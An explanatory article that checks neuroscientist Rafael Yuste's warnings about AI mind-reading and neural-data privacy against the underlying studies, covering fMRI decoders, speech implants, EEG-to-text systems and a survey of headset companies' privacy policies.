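# Rafael Yuste on AI, brain decoding and mental privacy

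## Yuste's argument that brain recordings will reveal thoughts

Rafael Yuste is a Spanish neuroscientist at Columbia University. He argues that computers will soon read people's thoughts from recordings of their brain activity, and that the law should protect these recordings before the devices that make them become common. He studied medicine in Madrid, moved into basic research, and has spent almost forty years studying how the brain works. He was one of the scientists behind the BRAIN Initiative, the research programme that President Obama launched in 2013 to develop better tools for recording and changing brain activity. Yuste (2025) describes his career and the political campaign that grew out of it in *Neuroderechos*. He now chairs the Neurorights Foundation, which he set up with the human rights lawyer Jared Genser to win legal protection for the brain and mind.

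Neurotechnology means devices and methods that record or change the activity of the nervous system. Implants are electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG), which most consumer headsets use, records weak electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs a large scanner and tracks brain activity indirectly, through slow changes in blood oxygen. Neural data is the information that any device gathers by measuring the nervous system. In their 2025 article *Mental privacy*, Yuste and the legal scholar Szoszkiewicz argued that the term should also cover muscle signals that reflect intended movements, which some wristbands pick up. Decoding means using a trained statistical model to infer from neural data what a person perceives, says, imagines or intends. Mental privacy is the protection of a person's mental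 activity, and of data that could reveal it, against access without consent.

### The mouse experiment

Yuste traces his worry to one experiment in his own laboratory. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) taught mice a simple task with stripes on a screen. A mouse earned water by licking a spout when the stripes drifted one way (the Go image), but had to refrain from licking when they drifted at right angles to that (the No-Go image). Practised mice almost never made a mistake.

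Researchers added two proteins to neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. One protein glows when the cell is active, so the researchers could film this activity with a laser and a microscope. The other makes the cell fire when light hits it. Using a hologram to split a second laser into separate spots, they could activate chosen cells without activating their neighbours.

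The films showed a group of about 14 cells that responded to the Go image in 88% of its appearances. A separate group responded to the No-Go image, but only 38% of the time. This decoding result is modest, since the team could tell apart two images that the mouse had trained on for days. The team then used a statistical model to identify the cells with the most influence over the rest of the Go group, and ran three tests. The score in the first two is the share of Go images that drew a lick minus the share of No-Go images that did.

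| What the mouse saw | What the lasers did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go image at normal contrast | Fired 6 to 13 cells outside the Go group | Score fell from 81.5% to 66.8% |
| Images at low contrast | Fired two influential Go cells | Score rose from 58.3% to 82.6% |
| Blank grey screen | Fired two influential Go cells | Whole Go group responded in about 5% of attempts; performance was 70.8% in those, 18.3% when only part of it responded |

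When Yuste retells the experiment, he focuses on the blank screen. He told Coda Story that the mice's behaviour was "identical" to their behaviour when they saw the real image. In December 2024 he told a Spanish Senate committee that his team had turned the mouse into a puppet that would do one thing or another depending on the image they put in (Senado, *Diario de Sesiones*, 2024).

The published numbers support a smaller claim. About 19 attempts in 20 failed to make the whole group respond. When it did respond, the mice began to lick after 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for a real image, but with six mice that difference was not statistically significant. The blank-screen test covered only the Go image, and when the team activated influential No-Go cells during the task, the No-Go group did not become more reliable.

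Other experiments still make the basic effect credible. In *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, researchers stimulated cells tuned to particular stripe orientations, and the mice chose correctly between orientations. This is closer to what Yuste described to the senators. A 2022 review, *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, discusses the two-cell result alongside studies in which researchers activated 10 to 30 cells at once.

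The team was delighted because inducing hallucinations on demand offered a new way to study schizophrenia. Yuste's interest was also personal. In a 2026 WIRED interview, available in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), he recalled working in a Madrid psychiatric hospital with patients so dangerous that he interviewed them alongside bodyguards. But after the experiment, he went home and could not sleep. He calls this his "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. According to La Prensa's *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*, he remembered thinking that "someone, not me" could use these techniques to turn human beings into puppets.

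Yuste reasoned that scientists will be able to do in humans tomorrow what they do in mice today. This method is still some way from human use, because it needs neurons that make foreign proteins, a window in the skull and a laboratory microscope over a head that cannot move. The paper's lead author, Luis Carrillo-Reid, said in *In New Study, DSI Researchers Controlled Behavior in a Mouse's Brain*, published by Columbia's Data Science Institute, that "we are still far from using these methods as treatments for patients".

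### The argument, step by step

The mouse experiment is mostly about changing a brain, while Yuste's argument about privacy is about reading one. He gave the senators a full version of it, which comes to this:

1. All mental activity arises from brain activity. Yuste's list includes thoughts, memories, emotions, decisions, beliefs, consciousness and the subconscious.
2. Neurotechnology can record brain activity, and large public programmes are making it better.
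3. AI can find the patterns that connect the recordings with what goes on in the mind.
4. So mental activity will become readable, including the part that the person is not aware of. Yuste called this a matter of time.
5. This would expose people far more than social media do, because companies would know more about users than users know about themselves.
6. Law has to come before mass adoption. Nobody can start the internet again from scratch, and Yuste regards Europe's data protection rules as a patch on a problem that legislators reached too late.

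Few neuroscientists would dispute that brain activity generates the mind, and the mouse experiment is decent evidence for it, since the firing of a small group of cells was sometimes enough to produce the behaviour. The problem is the step from there to reading minds. Yuste presented it to the senators as a simple inference: if a technology can record brain activity, and brain activity generates the mind, then the same technology can record the mind.

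That holds only if the device records the brain activity that matters. If *B* is the complete state of someone's brain and *T* is what they are thinking, Yuste's starting point amounts to *T* = *f*(*B*), meaning that the same brain state always comes with the same thought. But a device records only a measurement *M* = *g*(*B*) + noise, where *g* discards most of the detail in *B*. If two brain states with different thoughts produce the same measurement, no decoder can tell them apart from that measurement. AI can make better use of the information in *M*. It can also fill gaps with likely guesses, but those guesses come from what the model has learned about people or language in general, and they can be wrong about this person.

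"Decodable in principle" is a claim about *B* and "decodable with this headset" is a claim about *M*, so an argument for the first gives little support to the second.

### What limits a given device

How much information *g* loses depends on the instrument. In the mouse study, the team filmed single cells. An EEG electrode picks up the combined electrical field of many neurons through the skull. An fMRI scanner measures the slow response of blood to nearby neural activity. The mouse cells that represented the two striped images were intermixed in the same small patch of cortex, so an instrument that adds up activity over the whole patch would combine the two groups into one signal.

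A crude sensor might still tell the two images apart, because the Go image made more cells fire together than the No-Go image did, about 6.5 against 2.3. A decoder using that sensor could learn that more activity means Go and guess right much of the time. It would have found a correlate of what the mouse saw, but would hold no information about stripes. If a third image also excited many cells, the decoder would classify it as Go.

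Much of what devices infer about people is of this kind. A model that labels someone stressed or attentive has matched a recording to a category its makers chose in advance, and the label doesn't show what the person is stressed about. In *The Last Fortress*, Macmillan's extract from her book *The Battle for Your Brain*, Nita Farahany shares Yuste's alarm but accepts the distinction. She writes that the data "is not the same thing as our thoughts", but that algorithms are getting better at translating one into the other.

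Training data also limits decoders. A decoder learns from brain recordings matched to what the person was hearing, seeing or saying, and brains differ enough that a decoder trained on one person may work poorly on another. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste cite a study that used 175 hours of EEG recordings to identify almost half of 512 spoken phrases. Random guessing would get one in 512, so the signal does contain information about the phrases. But the decoder was choosing from a fixed list of phrases spoken aloud, which is very different from decoding free private thought. The study also found that accuracy rose with more data. This supports Yuste's argument, because a company with many customers wearing its headsets every day could gather far more data than a laboratory can.

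Unconscious thoughts are even harder to decode. Yuste told the senators that in principle everything can be decoded, "what is conscious and what is unconscious". Decoding an involuntary reaction to a picture is feasible, because the experimenter knows which picture was on the screen. But to train a decoder to detect an unconscious belief or wish, someone would have to supply the right answers, and the person wearing the device by definition doesn't know them.

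A weaker version of the argument still holds. Advertisers and insurers can profit from knowing when a person's attention rises, even if they don't know what the person is thinking, and a recording that shows signs of epilepsy is sensitive even if it contains no readable words. Stored recordings that reveal little now may also reveal more when analyzed with a better model in ten years, up to the limit of what the electrodes picked up. This is the best reason for passing laws early, and it applies even if nobody can read minds soon. In Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*, Yuste called the loss of mental privacy "a fight we have to fight today", because the loss could be irreversible.

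The comparison with social media does depend on strong decoding. Senator Mario Zubiaga saw this at the hearing, and asked why anyone would need to get into the brain if Instagram can already work out from people's likes what they will want next. Yuste agreed that the platforms know a great deal, but replied that a device in contact with the brain would reveal more than people know about themselves. With today's headsets that is doubtful. Yuste had himself helped to make the opposite case, with two examples that need no electrodes. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering and Agüera y Arcas, 2017) pointed out that typing patterns could help doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease earlier, and that the movements of people carrying smartphones could reveal early signs of cognitive decline.

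### How the forecast changed

That 2017 article came out of a three-day meeting at Columbia, where Yuste had gathered 25 specialists who called themselves the Morningside Group. Yuste and colleagues thought it "might take years or even decades" for neurotechnology to become part of daily life. They described the decoding of fMRI scans as rudimentary. A scan could show, for example, that someone was thinking of a person rather than a car.

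In *Why We Need a Universal Declaration for Neurorights*, Evans (2022) asked Yuste about his recent claim that mind-reading technology was less than a decade away, and Yuste began his defence with laboratory animals. In the Senate two years later, he said he expected people to be wearing a device on the head in five or ten years, though he added that he did not know how many. He also said that the devices then on sale were "not very powerful". His colleague Genser went further in their joint interview with Coda Story, predicting that within a few years wearable devices would turn thought into text at 75 to 80 words per minute. A surgical implant had reached about that speed in 2023, but Genser gave no reason to expect the same from a device outside the skull.

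In a June 2025 article, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste state that consumer devices worn on the scalp "can infer inner language", meaning words that a person imagines without trying to say them. Later in the article, they concede that such devices have limited resolution and that results vary considerably between individuals. They conclude by calling for prompt legislation, but add that "it is equally important to avoid alarmist narratives or overhyping potential harms".

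Five months later Yuste was less careful. He told Colado, in *Nos hallamos al comienzo de una revolución darwiniana de la neurociencia*, that companies were starting to sell headsets that can translate the words people form in their minds. *Neuroderechos*, which argues for urgent legal protection, appeared the same month. The change in his claims was partly justified, since between 2017 and 2025 laboratories using fMRI scanners and implants went from distinguishing between people and cars to producing whole sentences. Consumer headsets had no comparable breakthrough. The 2026 WIRED article, which is sympathetic to Yuste, reports that wearable EEG devices cannot decode thoughts as the laboratory systems do, although its author expects that to change.

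In 虎嗅网's version of the same article, Yuste predicts that in another ten years a machine will be able to interfere with human thought as his lasers interfered with the mice. The ten-year forecast in 2022 was for a machine that could read human thought.

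## What scanners and implants can decode

Before 2023, decoders that worked without surgery usually produced single words or short sentences. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) described a decoder that turned fMRI scans into continuous text. Jerry Tang was a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, and his adviser, the neuroscientist Alexander Huth, was one of the three people the team scanned. Huth told Scientific American that his excitement soon gave way to the thought, "We can look inside my brain."

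### How the fMRI decoder works

The decoder guesses text and checks each guess against the scan. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. Each participant listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). The team built a separate decoder for each person.
2. A language model turned the words of the stories into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning in context. The researchers used regression to learn how these numbers relate to activity in each voxel, a cube of brain tissue a few millimetres wide. The result is an encoding model, which takes any text and predicts the scan it would produce in that person.
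3. To decode a new scan, GPT-1, a predecessor of ChatGPT, proposes words that could plausibly come next.
4. The encoding model predicts a scan for each proposal. The decoder keeps the word sequences whose predictions best match the real scan, extends them with new proposals, and repeats.

The predicted scan for a word sequence *w* is *X*(*w*)*β*, where *X*(*w*) is the list of numbers for *w* and *β* is the set of regression weights. The decoder searches for a fluent *w* whose predicted scan is as close as possible to the recorded one.

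The output is a paraphrase partly because the blood signal is slow. A storyteller often gets through 30 words or more in ten seconds, so each scan mixes the traces of many words. Sentences with similar meanings are also represented by similar numbers, so the encoding model predicts nearly the same scan for them. Since the scan can't show which sentence the person heard, the language model fills in something that reads naturally. In Airhart's *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (2025), Huth says that what the team decodes "isn't actually language" but something above it.

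### A worked example

The team tested the decoders on a story they had kept out of the training data. In it, a woman jumps out of her boyfriend's car at night, meets a crying stranger and shares cigarettes with her. The paper's supplement includes the whole story beside the text decoded from each participant.

| What the narrator said | Participant | Decoded text from the same ten seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
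| She doesn't have her driver's license yet | 3 | "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" |
| The same sentence | 1 | "i had to get my license to drive" |
| The same sentence | 2 | "call a friend and ask him to drive" |
| She is a waitress at an ice cream parlor | 1 | "working in an engineering lab with a phd" |
| The stranger gave her seven cigarettes | 3 | "i took out a pack of gum" |

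The university and NIH both used the first row as an example in their announcements. The decoded text has the right topic but refers to the wrong person, since the narrator was talking about herself. The other rows match the original less closely. The narrator mentions cigarettes more than a dozen times, but the word doesn't appear in any of the three decoded texts.

UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) reports that the decoder's text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. The researchers also used BERTScore, which compares two texts by meaning. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) reports that, in a later test on the same story, a decoder built from ten hours of a person's own data scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance. That rules out luck, but it doesn't show how reliable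 any one sentence is.

The decoder does badly when measured word by word. Matuschak's notes on the preprint list word error rates of 0.92 to 0.94, which means that wrong, missing and added words together equalled more than nine-tenths of the original word count. Matuschak calls this measure misleading because the decoder aims for the gist. That is fair, but it makes it hard to defend Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's 2025 claim that the decoder's output captured "both the exact wording, and the overall meaning" of the stories. The decoder reproduced some words and phrases exactly, but it didn't reproduce the wording of the stories.

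### Imagined stories and silent films

The tests without sound matter more for Yuste's argument, because hearing a story isn't private thought. Participants imagined telling one-minute passages from five stories, and the researchers could identify the right story from the decoder's output. This is easier than reconstructing the story, because the output only has to resemble the right one more than it resembles the other four.

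Most of the decoded text was far off. In one passage, the narrator hopes to have missed a call from a wife who has changed her mind about leaving. One decoder produced "maybe she would come to me and say she misses me", which is surprisingly close, but its output then described her as dead. When the same participants imagined a visit to a Himalayan temple, another decoder produced text about a plane journey with a friend who had cancer.

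The participants also watched short silent films. According to Physics World, the decoded text resembled written descriptions of the films more than chance would predict. Some passages matched the action. When a shooting star crash-landed on the moon in the animated film *La Luna*, one decoder produced "i hear a crash and see a cloud of dust". But when a boy in the film climbed a giant star, another decoder produced a passage in which a man "squeezed my neck i think i broke it in half".

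As the last example suggests, inaccurate decoding is also a danger, though it gets less attention than accurate mind reading. The language model writes fluent first-person sentences whether or not the scan supports them, so a wrong result can look like a memory or a confession. Tang and Huth told Scientific American that nobody should use brain decoding in the legal system, or anywhere else that a mistake could have real consequences, and that the user should always be able to confirm the result.

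### Can a person resist?

The team ran two privacy tests. First, they tried decoders on people the decoders had not been trained on, and got unintelligible text. Second, they asked participants to resist decoding while a story played, by naming and imagining animals or telling themselves a different story. The decoder failed to recover the story being played, and Huth said "we couldn't decode anything about what they were thinking either".

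UT Austin said in its announcement that an authoritarian regime or an employer could not use the system on someone without their knowledge. Huth explained that a person has to lie perfectly still in a scanner for up to 15 hours and pay attention to the stories. Edmund Lalor, a neuroscientist at the University of Rochester who was not involved in the study, agreed in Ramakrishnan's *A 'brain decoder' can read minds. But how good is it?* (2023) that "we're very, very far away" from quickly reading anybody's mind without their knowing.

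In 2023 Yuste warned that AI could extract highly sensitive information from neural data and that gaps in regulation left companies free to decode and sell it. In Scientific American's article on the Texas decoder, he said he had been wrong to tell people to start worrying about mental privacy in five years. He called it "a fight we have to fight today."

Tang and Huth are closer to Yuste than their test results might suggest, and disagree with him mostly about how much a decoder can do today. Tang wanted policies in place while the technology was at an early stage, and Huth thought the reasonable possibilities for the next decade were "dystopian enough" to justify acting now. They also wanted to rule out decoding people without their knowledge, or while they are resting rather than doing a task.

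### Decoding a new person with less data

NIH concluded from the first privacy test that a decoder "could only work for the person on whom it was trained". Within two years, Tang and Huth found a way to make a decoder trained on one person work for another.

In their method, reference participants each listen to ten hours of stories in the scanner. A new person then spends 70 minutes listening to stories or watching silent films that the reference participants have also heard or seen. Because everyone's brain has responded to the same material, the researchers can fit a converter, a set of linear models that predict activity in each reference brain from activity in the new one. They run the new person's scans through the converter and apply the reference participants' decoders to the output.

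The 2024 conference version treated each of three participants in turn as the new person. Decoding scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance with a converter built from stories and 8.3 with one built from films. Both scores are more than half of the 15.3 achieved with ten hours of a person's own data. The journal version appeared in February 2025. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* quotes the decoder's output for the waitress sentence: "I was at a job I thought was boring. I had to take orders". This is one selected example, but it is much closer to the original than the engineering lab example.

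People can still resist decoding, according to Airhart, and a new person still has to cooperate for an hour. But that person could consent to a study of how people watch cartoons without knowing that their data could be used to decode the stories they hear. Tang and Huth raised this problem themselves, writing that using one kind of material for alignment and another for training can "obscure the relationship" between the data a person gives and what others can decode from it. They called for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy. This problem is more useful evidence for Yuste's case than the claim about exact wording.

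Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025) have since extended this work to patients. In *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, they transferred decoders to two people whose strokes had caused aphasia, a language disorder, and recovered the gist of films and stories. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, used the same approach with four healthy people to map which parts of the brain respond to which meanings. They didn't decode text in that study, but the transferred models improved with more reference participants and more data from each. If decoders improve in the same way, enough reference data could reduce the amount a new person has to contribute.

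Other groups are also making progress. *Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data* (2026) describes a decoder that beats existing ones on several measures. Neuroscience News' *Brain decoder translates visual thoughts into text* covers "mind captioning", which generates descriptions of videos that people watch or imagine. Data from the individual still matters a great deal. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), based on 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people, concludes that collecting more data from one person improves decoding more than adding people does. All of these systems need an fMRI scanner.

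### Speech implants

Implants lose far less information than scanners because their electrodes record the firing of adjacent neurons. Surgeons place speech implants in the motor cortex, which controls movement, to help people whose paralysis prevents them from speaking clearly. Until 2025 these systems relied on attempted speech, in which the user tries to talk even if no sound comes out.

In 2023, an implant from the University of California, San Francisco, reached about 75 words per minute and drove an avatar with the patient's voice and facial expressions. In *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns*, Yuste (2025) wrote that this study "decoded mental speech". That phrase blurs the line between attempted speech and inner speech, which matters for privacy because people who attempt to speak have chosen to communicate, while inner speech includes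 everything they have chosen to keep to themselves. Yuste knew the difference, since two months earlier he and Szoszkiewicz had correctly described a 2024 implant, with accuracy of up to 97.5%, as decoding attempted speech.

The study that prompted Yuste's essay decoded inner speech. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with brain implants, three of whom had the motor neuron disease ALS and one of whom had had a stroke. They found that imagining a word produces a weaker version of the brain activity produced by trying to say it. In one participant, a simple decoder choosing among seven words was right 72.6% of the time for inner speech and 97.9% for attempted speech. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

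Three of the four participants then silently said whole sentences to themselves as they saw them on a screen, while the system decoded them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%.

Yuste summarised this as, "The researchers can detect 125,000 imagined words with 74% precision." The 74% is 100% minus the lowest error rate, 26%, so it is the best result, not a typical one. The 125,000 is the size of the dictionary the system could choose from, and the researchers tested it on far fewer words. The participants also cooperated, supplying up to an hour of inner speech for training in addition to earlier recordings of attempted speech. The result is still impressive, and an accurate summary would have supported Yuste's argument.

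### Leaks and the mental password

Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce. They had one participant memorise three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in those directions. They could decode each position in the sequence from a speech area of the motor cortex, probably because she was repeating the directions to herself. The signal disappeared when she had only one arrow to remember, or a line drawing she could remember as a picture. It grew stronger when they told her to memorise the arrows in words. The effect was weaker in a second participant.

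In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial, as expected if the participants were counting in their heads. For this analysis, the researchers restricted the decoder's output to numbers, which made the task much easier.

Free thought was much harder to decode. The team asked participants to think about, for example, a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers chose not to publish it because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what people were thinking, and they reported that they could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thinking. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste had cited a 2024 report by Kunz's team for the possibility of "eavesdropping" on private verbal thought, a word that is reasonable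 for counting and memorised directions.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech at better than chance, so a patient's existing implant could in principle reveal words they never meant to say. One of two remedies the team tested was to train the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This works because brain activity also signals whether the person intends to move. In offline tests, it blocked inner speech without making attempted speech harder to decode.

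The other remedy was a password phrase, and the system ignored inner speech until the user thought of it. The phrase was apparently "chitty chitty bang bang", judging by a file name in the team's dataset, also titled *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025). In one participant, the system correctly detected the phrase or its absence 98.75% of the time.

Both methods prevent the device from outputting private words, but they wouldn't stop a company that holds the raw recordings from running a different decoder on them, which is the situation that worries Yuste. He doesn't mention either method in his essay, moving straight from the implants to the possibility of decoding mental processes with EEG caps.

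### Intentions before awareness

Some implants can detect plans as well as words. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* (2025) describes Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down in a car crash. Besides the usual implant in her motor cortex, she had one in her posterior parietal cortex, a region associated with reasoning, attention and planning. When she imagined playing an on-screen piano, the system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play. To her, it felt as if "the keys just automatically hit themselves".

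Richard Andersen, the Caltech neuroscientist who led the trial, also recorded from this region while a participant played blackjack. Some neurons responded to the value of a card, some responded to the running total of the hand, and others became active when the player decided whether to take another card. In a separate study, his group decoded a very small vocabulary of inner speech from the parietal cortex of two people. The implant company Synchron says, in unpublished work, that it can detect a user's mistake just before the user notices it.

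These results give some support to Yuste's claim to the Spanish senators that unconscious activity can be decoded. But Smith became aware of her intention a fraction of a second later, and her practice sessions gave the researchers the right answers to train on. They would not have those answers for an unconscious belief or wish. Nita Farahany says that developers all hope to decode an earlier stage, the "subconscious precursor to thought". Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who is trying to identify signs of psychiatric illness in brain activity, is sceptical of the larger predictions. "It's not magic," she says, because what an implant can decode depends on its training data, which is hard to get.

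## What consumer headsets reveal and who keeps the data

Anyone can buy an EEG headband online for a few hundred dollars, unlike a speech implant or an fMRI scanner. Yuste claims that AI can already decode inner language from scalp recordings. He also claims that headset companies take ownership of their customers' recordings and reserve the right to sell them.

### The coffee order

Yuste told Spanish senators that a group at the University of Sydney had used an EEG cap and generative AI a year earlier to decode the mental language of 19 volunteers, according to the Senado transcript. He said the group had decoded about 40 to 50% of the words the volunteers were thinking. He described this as "already on the table" and recommended a video in which a young man imagines ordering coffee at Starbucks, and the computer produces a greeting, an order for a double latte and a thank-you.

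The example matches DeWave, which the University of Technology Sydney (2023) announced that December as a portable system that can "decode silent thoughts and turn them into text". Neuroscience News' *AI and EEG Transform Silent Thoughts to Text*, which reprints the announcement, reports 29 participants, not 19, and an accuracy of around 40% on a scale called BLEU-1.

*DeWave* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used ZuCo, a public set of recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles while wearing a 128-channel laboratory EEG cap. No one was asked to imagine anything. An eye tracker recorded which word each person was looking at, so the researchers could cut the EEG into one piece per word. DeWave matches the EEG to the nearest of 2,048 stored patterns and passes the result to BART, a language model, which writes the text.

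The researchers acknowledged that reading data does not fully match the idea of "silent speech", and that DeWave's accuracy "remains far from real-life scenarios". The coffee order can't have come from these experiments. Even if the video is genuine, one good result doesn't show how often the system works.

Yuste also misread the score. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of words in the output that also appear in the correct text, in any order. DeWave scored 41.35 with the eye tracker and 20.5 without it. For a review praising a story "told by the man who wrote it", the output included "a film about but movie was written, the author who wrote it". The words "the", "who", "wrote" and "it" count as matches, though the output barely makes sense.

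### What happened when noise replaced the EEG

Even this score depends on help that no real user could get. A language model normally writes one word at a time, basing each new word on those it has already written. In teacher forcing, researchers replace those earlier words with the correct ones. If the sentence begins "The film was" and the model writes "The dog", the software changes "dog" to "film" before the model guesses the next word. This is a standard way to train language models, but in a decoding test it gives the model much of the text it is supposed to decode.

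One of DeWave's published examples shows the effect. The person was reading about "the Tinseltown assembly line", and the output contains "the beginningseltowns". The software had apparently split "Tinseltown" in two, so the model received "Tin" and could finish the word without any brain recording.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested whether the recordings contributed anything. They took the earlier model by Wang and Ji that Duan's team had used as a baseline, and replaced the EEG with random numbers during training, testing or both. These are the BLEU-1 scores:

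| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

The model did as well on noise as on EEG. Given noise, it finished the same word, writing "the sameseltown". Without teacher forcing, it often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. For a lukewarm film review, it wrote, "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." Without teacher forcing, another language model, T5, did slightly better on EEG than on noise, scoring 16.6 against 15.5. The recordings may have helped T5 a little, but not enough to produce usable text.

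DeWave's score of 41 is no evidence that it was reading anyone's brain, because its developers had kept the same teacher forcing and beaten the older model by only 1.2 points. Jo and colleagues did not test DeWave, however, so they did not prove that it learned nothing from EEG. Yiqun Duan, DeWave's lead author, apparently accepted their criticism, since he co-wrote the paper that made it. The paper appeared seven months before Yuste spoke to the Senate.

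*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several leading systems still cannot generate useful text without teacher forcing. For its new benchmark, participants read and imagined the same texts over eight days, which should make it easier to check whether a decoder that works on read text also works on imagined text.

### Typing and speaking aloud

In August 2025, Yuste wrote that several studies, "including one by Meta", had demonstrated "effective language decoding with EEG caps". The Meta study was probably the one on Brain2Qwerty, a system that reconstructs sentences from the brain activity of people typing them. Its developers tested it with EEG and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and needs a large scanner.

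*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) reports an average character error rate of 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added characters as a share of the correct text. At 67%, a 30-character sentence needs about 20 corrections, so it is hard to call the EEG result effective. Even the best EEG participant had a higher error rate (61%) than the worst MEG participant (45%).

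Better AI also helped much less with the EEG cap. Compared with an older neural network, Brain2Qwerty improved the error rate 2.25-fold with MEG but only 1.14-fold with EEG, as one would expect if the EEG signal had already lost most of the relevant detail. Typing also involves moving the fingers, and the team separately measured how well the system could tell which hand was typing. A decoder that picks up finger movements would have no such signal to decode when someone is just thinking.

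The strongest EEG result comes from *Scaling Law in Neural Data* (Sato, Tomeoka and colleagues, 2024), the study of 512 spoken phrases that Yuste has cited. All the recordings came from one person. The decoder ranked the right phrase first 48.5% of the time and in its top ten 76% of the time. But scalp electrodes also pick up electrical activity from the face and jaw muscles used in speaking, and the researchers acknowledge that these signals can overshadow the ones from the brain. The decoder could therefore be less accurate when the person stops moving their mouth.

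Sato and colleagues think enough data would make an open-vocabulary device feasible. Researchers have since turned to silent speech and smaller sensors. *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on decoding silent speech with electrodes around the ear, which would fit into headphones much more easily than a full cap. It also cites a system that combines EEG with muscle signals. Silent speech often means mouthing words, so methods that decode it may not work for words a person only imagines.

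These experiments used reading, typing and speaking, and none showed a retail headset decoding inner speech. To support their claim about inner language, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste describe the EEG language study in which a person spoke aloud.

### What headsets can detect

Headsets are better at detecting broad states than words. Drowsiness changes the rhythm of the EEG across much of the brain, so a few electrodes can pick it up. The company SmartCap sells a headpiece that detects microsleeps, and transport and manufacturing firms use it. Headsets can also control a phone app by detecting the P300, a brain response that appears about 300 milliseconds after someone notices something rare or important to them.

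Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that consumer devices can infer attention, relaxation and basic emotions such as fear or happiness with "satisfactory accuracy". They also say these devices can infer sexual orientation, but cite no study for it.

The concern that headsets could reveal signs of illness is more solid. Doctors already use EEG to detect epilepsy, and a consumer headset could record some of the same abnormal patterns. Pauzauskie, Genser and Yuste went further in *Protecting Neural Data Privacy* in December 2024, writing that consumer devices can also diagnose anxiety, stroke, sleep disorders and mild cognitive impairment. Eight months earlier, Yuste and Genser had listed anxiety and stroke among the conditions that portable devices would probably help to diagnose "in the future".

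That list appears in *Safeguarding Brain Data*, the Neurorights Foundation's study of headset companies by Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024). They did not test whether the products work, but they quote the researchers Anna Wexler and Peter Reiner, who found "little evidence" for companies' claims that EEG products alter mental states and behaviour. A headset that fails to improve someone's focus could still record sensitive data, but the finding is a reason to be careful about relying on a sales page for what a headset can do.

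### What the 30 companies' policies allow

Genser and colleagues searched the internet for devices that record neural data and that people can buy without going through a doctor or researcher. They excluded medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it. They found 30 companies, including Flow, although stimulation is the only technology they list for its headset.

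They then collected each company's privacy policy and user agreements. Two researchers separately coded every document, and a third helped settle disagreements. The team also contacted each company up to three times, starting in August 2023, and eleven replied.

| Question | Result for the 30 companies |
| --- | --- |
| Can the company access customers' neural data? | 29 apparently can, without meaningful limits; 1 cannot |
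| Can it share personal data with third parties? | 20 can in some circumstances; 1 cannot; 9 are unclear |
| Does it sell data? | 2 imply that they do; 4 say they do not; 24 do not mention it |
| Can customers delete their data? | 14 explicitly offer this, some only in certain places; 16 do not mention it |

Yuste told the senators that all 30 companies take ownership of the data and that 29 authorise themselves to sell it. The second figure is wrong, because four companies say they do not sell data. Even if silence counts as permission, the most he could claim is 26. Twenty-nine is the number of companies with access to the data. Genser and colleagues also use it for sharing, by adding the nine companies whose position is unclear to the 20 that say they can share. Yuste also described the companies as American and Canadian, but the list includes firms from Austria and India.

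The claim about ownership is also wrong. A company can have access to data without owning it, and EMOTIV's privacy policy describes the customer as "the owner of the data". The exception on access is the Austrian company g.tec, whose Unicorn headset sends recordings to the customer's own computer. The company told the researchers that it cannot see these recordings.

Even 29 may be too high a count of companies with unlimited access. According to FocusCalm's policy, EEG recordings stay in the app on the customer's device, and the app deletes them after each use. Genser and colleagues describe this policy but still count only one company as lacking access.

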